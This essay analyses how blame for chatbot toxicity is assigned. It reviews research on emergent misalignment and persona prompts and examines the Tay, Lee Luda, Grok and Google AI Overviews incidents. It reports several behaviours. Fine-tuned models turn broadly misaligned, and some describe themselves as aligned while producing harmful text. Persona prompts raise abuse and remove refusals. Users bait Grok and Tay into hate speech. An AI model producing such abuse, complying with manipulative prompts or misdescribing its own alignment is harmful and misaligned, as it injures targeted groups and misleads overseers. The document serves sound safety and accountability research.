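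Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with ordinary advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested the copies with 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in every field caused misaligned answers, but correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

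The comparison between right and wrong answers shows that fine-tuning on these subjects doesn't by itself cause misalignment. It doesn't rule out a contribution from pretraining. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", responded most to the speech of morally questionable characters in the pretraining text they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

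*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the same idea using a small set of internal directions that the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout the bad fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of cases. If this is right, pretraining supplies the character and fine-tuning brings it out, so a label that names only one of these causes is incomplete.

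This explanation is incomplete. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. The form of the data therefore matters as well as the content. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad fine-tuning may also blur the differences between the characters a model can play, which would be more general damage than a shift towards a villain.

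Developers could easily miss misalignment as it develops. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent bad data, although tests detected no misalignment at that level. Just 35 training steps on secure code removed almost all the misalignment. A company could therefore remove the fault in a routine update before anybody investigated a complaint.

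Asking the chatbot also would not establish whether its training data or its prompt caused the toxic output. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad data. Some versions described themselves as misaligned, consistent with their behaviour, but others produced harmful text while identifying as aligned AI systems.

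Misalignment and toxicity are different measures, though. A suggestion to rob a bank, for example, is harmful but not abusive. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that scores abusive and toxic content separately from seven other behaviours, such as deception and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours, so the overall rate can't show how often bad fine-tuning leads to insults.

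### Changing the persona in the system prompt

Deployers who can't retrain a model can still change its behaviour with a system prompt, and researchers can test this without access to the weights. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told the model behind ChatGPT to speak like one of 90 personas, from Muhammad Ali to "a bad person". They asked it to say something bad about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. For each pair of persona and subject, they generated five answers and recorded the highest Perspective score. They also measured how often the model complied with a request for toxic content.

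| Persona | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The weights and questions were the same in every row, so the persona is what made the answers more abusive and nearly eliminated refusals. But the questions were hostile, so the table doesn't show how the model would answer an ordinary question, such as a customer's question about a refund, as "a bad person". In a second test, the model completed sentences from the 2020 study, using prompts from the whole range of toxicity. The average toxicity of its completions rose from 0.09 with no persona to 0.42 with one.

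*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) also found significantly more toxicity with personas such as "a nasty person". Personas affected refusals differently across models, and some made a model more likely to refuse.

In a newer experiment, from April 2026, Reani, Zhang and Tian (*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*) kept the user's side of whole conversations fixed. They prepared 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They ran every script on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash three times: with no persona, with a sarcastic persona, and with a cold, unemotional persona. Another language model, calibrated with human ratings, then rated the 90,000 replies on scales from 1 to 7. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

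In the first third of the conversations, the sarcastic persona raised ratings for inappropriate communication by 3.4 points for DeepSeek, 3.5 for GPT and 4.6 for Gemini. Ratings for harm rose by about two to three points. These users had mostly asked ordinary questions about money, health or films, so a system prompt can make a chatbot unpleasant without provocation from the user.

The effect then faded in DeepSeek and GPT, although the instruction stayed the same. The gap between their sarcastic persona and the normal assistant shrank by more than half over the conversation, while Gemini stayed nearly as sarcastic as it began. Sarcasm also faded faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment. The system prompt therefore explains a model's tone better in the tenth reply than in the ninetieth, and how much it explains depends on the model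 and the topic.

Reani and colleagues separately tested an openly harmful persona, with 100 trials for each model. GPT refused or overrode the instruction every time, and Gemini followed it every time. Every DeepSeek trial ended in a block or an error from the surrounding service, so those trials provide little evidence of what the model itself would have written. A deployer who wrote this system prompt would have caused abuse with Gemini but not with GPT. Whether the prompt or the missing safeguard should be labeled the cause depends on which of the two the investigator takes for granted.

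A language model wrote the scripts in advance, so the simulated users never reacted to the replies. A real person might answer sarcasm with an insult and make the next reply worse. Fixing the user's messages isolates the effect of the system prompt, but it also removes this kind of escalation.

### Why shares of blame need not add up

Most of these experiments found that the effect of one factor depended on another. For example, suppose a company trains one version of a chatbot on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then measures how many of each version's replies are toxic.

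| Training data | Neutral prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1% | 15% |
| Unfiltered | 5% | 45% |

When given toxic prompts, the unfiltered version produces 45 toxic replies in 100. Filtering the data would have reduced this to 15, preventing 30 of the 45, or 67 percent. Neutral prompts would have reduced it to 5, preventing 40 of the 45, or 89 percent. The two shares add up to 156 percent because many of the toxic replies needed both the unfiltered data and the toxic prompt. Removing either one would have prevented these replies, so they count towards both shares.

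The effects are different when measured from the safest combination. Unfiltered data alone raises the rate from 1 to 5 percent, an increase of 4 points, and toxic prompts alone raise it by 14 points. Together they raise it by 44 points, which is 26 more than the sum of their separate effects. A scheme that allows only one cause for each incident cannot attribute those 26 points to unfiltered data and toxic prompts acting together.

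One way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the increase each cause brings over every order in which the causes can be introduced. Here the data add 4 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, an average of 17. The prompt adds 14 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 27. The total is 44, so the data get 39 percent of the blame and the prompt 61 percent. This is a reasonable rule for dividing a fine between two companies, but it doesn't predict what either remedy would achieve.

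Whether two causes interact depends on how one measures their effects. Longpre and colleagues reported the chance of at least one toxic output in 25, which can be converted into a rough rate for single outputs. For non-toxic prompts, that rate is 2.1 percent without a filter and 0.9 percent with the strictest one. For toxic prompts, the rates are 7.2 and 3.1 percent. The filter cut the rate by somewhat more than half in both cases, which suggests that it worked equally well for both kinds of prompt. In percentage points, however, the reduction was about three times as large for toxic prompts.

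The best remedy also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose the company releases the unfiltered version of the invented chatbot, and 100 of its first 10,000 prompts are toxic. The toxic prompts produce 45 toxic replies, and the 9,900 neutral ones produce 495. Replacing every toxic prompt with a neutral one would prevent 40 of these 540 toxic replies, while filtering the training data would prevent 426. An editor who logs one of the 45 replies can reasonably label it "prompting", even though filtering the data would prevent far more toxic replies overall.

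## Tay, Lee Luda, Grok and Google AI Overviews under each scheme

A company can replay a conversation with different data or instructions, but an outsider classifying a real incident usually has only screenshots and the company's explanation. The public explanations for four well-known incidents differ widely. Microsoft blamed users for the behaviour of its chatbot Tay, the press blamed training data for the behaviour of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, xAI blamed old instructions for Grok's posts, and Google said little about why its search engine gave racist answers.

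### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve by talking to people. Within a day it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify. He said Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay under many conditions, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee apologised, took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

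Copying may explain many of Tay's racist and sexist tweets, which users prompted by asking it to "repeat after me", according to The Root's *How Social Media Turned Microsoft's Teen Chatbot, 'Tay,' Into a Nazi-Loving Racist*. But it can't explain all of Tay's abuse. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a chatbot that began by parroting people and ended by producing abuse of its own, and Gizmodo's *Here Are the Microsoft Twitter Bot's Craziest Racist Rants* mentions offensive replies that nobody had prompted. If Tay learned these from earlier messages, its users supplied training data as well as prompts.

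### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Screenshots then showed it expressing hatred or disgust for lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities. Some men also manipulated it into sexual conversations, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Scatter Lab suspended the service 20 days after launch. VICE's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning To Talk Like a Racist Asshole* reports that the company apologised for the hateful remarks and for communicating poorly about its use of customers' data.

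The data came from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected couples' private chats through another product, Science of Love, which analyses how much affection their messages contain. Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* puts the total at about 10 billion pieces of conversation. It also describes protests by Science of Love users amid reports that real names and bank account numbers had leaked.

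TNW (2021) traced the hate speech directly to these chats. This is plausible, since people write things to a partner that they would not publish. Showing it would require comparing the chatbot with a version trained on other text.

On January 15, Scatter Lab decided to discard the chatbot's database and conversation model because of users' concerns (Asia Business Daily, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). In April, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for illegally using personal information (Dissent, 2021, *KR developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach*). Both measures addressed privacy. Discarding the data also removed the suspected source of the abuse, but nobody had to establish that it was the source.

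### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when someone tags it in a post on X, which Musk also owns. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The company changed Grok's published system prompt that weekend, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Under the new version, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The second instruction required such claims to be well substantiated, as quoted in Informed Comment (2025).

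On July 8, a troll account with a Jewish surname insulted children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. In replies, Grok linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, praised Hitler as the man to deal with the problem, and endorsed measures like those of the Holocaust. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

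Later that week, xAI apologised and gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that feeds Grok had brought back a set of old instructions. These stayed in force for 16 hours. The company ran "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and observing what changes, and singled out three lines. They told Grok to:

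- be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people;
- understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the reply;
- answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the prompt instead of the underlying language model. Experts whom Czopek had consulted before this statement took a broader view, pointing to Grok's training, which included posts from X, as well as its instructions.

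### Google AI Overviews, August 2026

AI Overviews are machine-written answers, based on material from web pages, that Google displays above its search results. On August 20, 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", they got advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about Indians, but the same search about a Briton returned a suggestion to make tea.

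The answers varied by religion and nationality. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims but got nothing similar for Christians or Hindus. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports for Euronews that a query about an Italian produced remarks about charm, while one about an Algerian produced police numbers. For a Haitian, the answer was that nationality made no difference.

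Google replied on X on August 20 that the results for this type of search were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that the answers depended on the exact search and did not single out one group. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also pointed to the word "alone". By August 26, the same searches produced general remarks or a request for more context.

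None of this explains why "alone" was alarming beside one nationality and harmless beside another. Experts told reporters that models reproduce stereotypes that recur in their training data. The French technology site Next then tried similar prompts on the separate Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones and treated Roma people as dangerous. A bias shared by three companies' models suggests a shared source, such as text from the web. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only after Next rephrased the statement as a question.

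The web pages that AI Overviews drew on may also have contributed. Three weeks earlier, Google had blamed source websites for AI Overviews' different responses to people who wanted only a white doctor and people who wanted only a Black one (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026)).

A third possibility is that a safety feature misfired. Giving emergency numbers is a good response to someone who writes "I'm alone with my attacker". If the model associated certain nationalities with danger, the same feature could have treated the mention of one as a sign of an emergency. This is conjecture, but it would fit Google's remark about the word "alone".

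### The four incidents in one table

Entries marked "published" are labels from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* (Tay), *Incident 106* (Lee Luda) and *Incident 1146* (Grok). All other entries are new codings that apply each scheme's definitions to the facts above.

| Scheme | Tay | Lee Luda | Grok | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT harm subdomain | Exposure to toxic content (published) | Exposure to toxic content, later changed to compromise of privacy (both published) | Exposure to toxic content (published) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
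| MIT codes for cause | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| IBM category | Spreading toxicity where users sought the abuse, toxic output elsewhere | Toxic output | Toxic output, or spreading toxicity where users sought the abuse | No good fit among the entries for toxic or harmful output |
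| Failure modes of Li and colleagues | Weakness to adversarial prompting, malicious use | Poor training data, problematic data collection and use | Failure to meet contextual norms, weakness to adversarial prompting, failed guardrails | Failure to meet contextual norms |
| RealHarm cause | Intentional abuse | Model flaw | Technical flaw, if xAI's explanation is right | Model flaw |

The published MIT codes for cause are the same for Tay, Lee Luda and Grok, although the explanations for the three cases have almost nothing in common. The scheme could distinguish them. If users caused Tay's abusive output, its codes should be "Human", "Intentional" and "Post-deployment". If Scatter Lab chose bad data for Lee Luda, the codes should be "Human", "Unintentional" and "Pre-deployment". If an xAI update was at fault for Grok's output, they should be "Human", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment".

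Software assigned all three sets of published codes, and it gave most incidents the same values. At an earlier count, 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database had these codes, of which 699 were coded "AI" and 958 "Post-deployment". Together, these two codes therefore show little more than that a chatbot went wrong after its release.

Lee Luda's harm label changed without any new evidence. The first version of the record had toxic content as its only subdomain. The second, on the AI Incident Database's Japanese page, *インシデント 106*, has privacy as its main subdomain, with toxic content and unfair discrimination as additional subdomains. Both versions rest on 13 reports, and no person corrected the second one. Privacy is a defensible choice, since it was the issue that led to a fine. But a count of toxic incidents by main subdomain will now miss one of the best-known cases of a chatbot using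 hate speech.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy describes the same event much more fully. On a test copy of the record, the AI Incident Database lists six known technical failures for Lee Luda. Three concern the abuse: adversarial data, distributional bias and inappropriate training content. The others are unauthorized data, inadequate anonymization and unsafe exposure or access. These labels would lead an investigator to look at both the users and the chats, neither of which appears in the MIT codes.

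Li and colleagues list 14 failure modes, but none is a faulty system prompt, which is how xAI explained Grok's posts. "Failure to meet contextual norms" describes Grok's behavior but doesn't explain it. "Failed guardrails" is also a reasonable label, because Grok's account announced on the evening of July 8 that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. A working filter could have stopped the posts whatever their cause.

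RealHarm has the opposite problem with Grok, since each of its three causes matches a public explanation of the incident. Musk's remark about manipulation suggests intentional abuse, the old code that xAI blamed is a technical flaw, and the experts' comments about training suggest a model flaw. If a scheme allows only one cause per incident, the coder has to choose which explanation to accept.

A conversation in RealHarm makes "intentional abuse" a less certain label for Tay. A user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay denied it. Le Jeune and colleagues labelled the hazards as misinformation and discrimination. The question itself is not an attack, and the user may have asked it in good faith. The case for blaming users rests on Microsoft's account of other people's behaviour, which the recorded conversation doesn't show.

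The answers in AI Overviews are difficult to classify because the insult appears only when a reader compares the answers for different nationalities. Advice to lock the door contains no slur or threat, and it may be sensible for someone in danger. A grader who saw only the answer about an Algerian might well pass it. In Rauh and colleagues' terms, this is a distributional harm, so the table lists the incident under unfair discrimination instead of toxic content.

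### Nearest cause, contributing causes and responsibility

Much of the disagreement over Grok arises because some schemes classify by nearest cause, some by contributing cause and some by responsibility. The nearest cause is the last event before the output that helped to produce it. A contributing cause is anything that made the output more likely, however early it came. Responsibility belongs to whoever had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so, and assigning it is partly a moral or legal judgment.

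Grok praised Hitler after a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the supposed problem of anti-white hatred. The question immediately preceded the reply and invited an extreme answer, so a coder looking for the nearest cause would choose the user's prompt. Li and colleagues' coding rule also suggests adversarial prompting as the cause.

But Engadget reports that Grok also included Nazi references in some replies unprompted. The nearest cause of those would be either the instructions or the posts above the reply. Two posts from the same afternoon could have different nearest causes, then, although the database groups them in one incident. Grok's posts that day about a man in Minnesota have a separate record, which the AI Incident Database also files under toxic content.

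A list of contributing causes has to include at least five things.

The evidence is strongest for the old instructions as the cause. xAI found the lines by experiment and gave their wording, a starting time and a duration. The timing also fits, since sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific time ends at 3 p.m. the next day (6 p.m. Eastern), about when Grok's account began to disown the posts.

Grok's hateful replies depended on both those instructions and the surrounding posts. xAI found that the line about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have declined to join in. In a friendly thread about baseball, the same line might have produced nothing worse than slang.

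Users' questions made some of Grok's replies more extreme. xAI acknowledged that certain prompts could lead Grok to give unethical opinions in order to engage the user. Musk's phrase "too compliant" covers two causes, the user's request and Grok's compliance with it.

The model also contributed, although xAI blamed the prompt. None of the three prompt lines mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler. They told Grok to be blunt and to match the thread, but Grok needed some knowledge of antisemitic memes to recognise one and continue it. Its training also affected how readily it would follow such instructions. Reani and colleagues found that this readiness varied greatly among the models they tested.

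Finally, no filter stopped the posts before they appeared on X.

The dates are the strongest reason to doubt that the old instructions explain everything. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) collects news stories from July 6 about Grok repeating a stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood. The faulty update came at 11 p.m. on July 7. It can explain why Grok's posts became much worse on July 8, but it can't have caused the earlier posts, which must have had another source, such as the changes xAI made around July 4 or the model's training. The OECD's monitor combines the two episodes in one entry, which makes it harder to see that they need separate explanations. The entry lists four types of harm but has no field for the cause.

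Later events are weaker evidence. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X investigated new racist posts by Grok in March. xAI had removed the old instructions by then, so Grok could produce such content without them. But xAI had also replaced the model, starting with Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and the later posts may have had different causes.

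Responsibility is much easier to assign than cause, because xAI controlled each step that may have contributed. The company trained the model, wrote the instructions, released the update and decided what to check before Grok posted. The people who baited Grok share some of the blame for the replies they sought, but xAI could expect baiting when it put the chatbot on a public network.

In Microsoft's statement about Tay, Peter Lee named a group of users as the cause and accepted full responsibility on the company's behalf. These two claims are consistent because Microsoft had chosen to let strangers shape what Tay posted. A scheme with a single field for cause and responsibility could record only one of them.

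The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer and the deployer, which come closer to recording responsibility but should be read with care. It lists Microsoft and the chatbot itself ("Taybot") as both developers and deployers of Tay, and xAI and Grok as deployers of Grok. For Lee Luda, it lists Facebook Messenger as the deployer, although Scatter Lab ran the service and paid the penalty.

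### Evidence that would settle the labels

Anyone outside xAI who wanted to check its explanation would need several things that the company's statement does not supply:

- the complete text that Grok received for each abusive reply, including the old instructions and the earlier posts in the thread;
- the exact version of the model, and what xAI had changed in it before July 4;
- the number of replies during the 16 hours and in the preceding days, with the share that were abusive;
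- the results of the ablations, as rates instead of a conclusion;
- a record of which filters were running and what they blocked.

A published system prompt is only a partial substitute. A separate piece of code gave Grok the faulty lines, so a public copy is useful only if it includes everything that other code adds before the model starts writing.

With this material, xAI or an independent tester could replay the threads and change one thing at a time. Suppose 1,000 unchanged replays produced 200 abusive replies. If removing the three lines reduced this to 5, the tester could justifiably label the system prompt a contributing cause. If neutral questions in the same threads still produced 120, baiting by users would account for less of the abuse than Musk implied. If another company's model, given the same lines and threads, produced only 10, Grok's training would also be a contributing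 cause. All three results could occur together.

Outsiders have run a limited version of this test before. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. Informed Comment reports that independent researchers got similar responses by putting instructions about the subject before ordinary questions. This showed that an instruction was enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the researchers had guessed the actual wording. For July, xAI has published the three lines, but a fair test would still need the same model and threads.

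Less evidence would be enough to identify the cause of Lee Luda's hateful replies. Scatter Lab said that the chatbot's database consisted of separate sentences. If the chatbot took replies from it, an investigator could search the database for each hateful reply in the screenshots. An exact match would be strong evidence that the reply came from a message a real person had sent. If there was no match, the model might have composed the reply from patterns in the chats or picked it up from the conversation. Scatter Lab decided to discard the database and the model, which protected the people whose messages it had used but removed the best means of finding where the replies came from.

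Microsoft could settle most of the argument over Tay with a log matching each offensive tweet to the messages before it. Tweets that copied a user's words on request would count as adversarial prompting. For the rest, Microsoft would have to disclose whether earlier conversations had changed the model and test a pre-launch copy on the same messages.

Google would need to disclose which web pages each answer drew on and whether a safety feature had supplied the emergency numbers. It would also have to repeat every search many times because, as Mitra points out, the answers probably vary with the user, the place and the time, and Google may choose among several responses at random. The comparison should therefore be of how often searches for each nationality return a warning. Outsiders could have measured that in the days after August 20, but only Google could run the old version once it had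 changed the answers.
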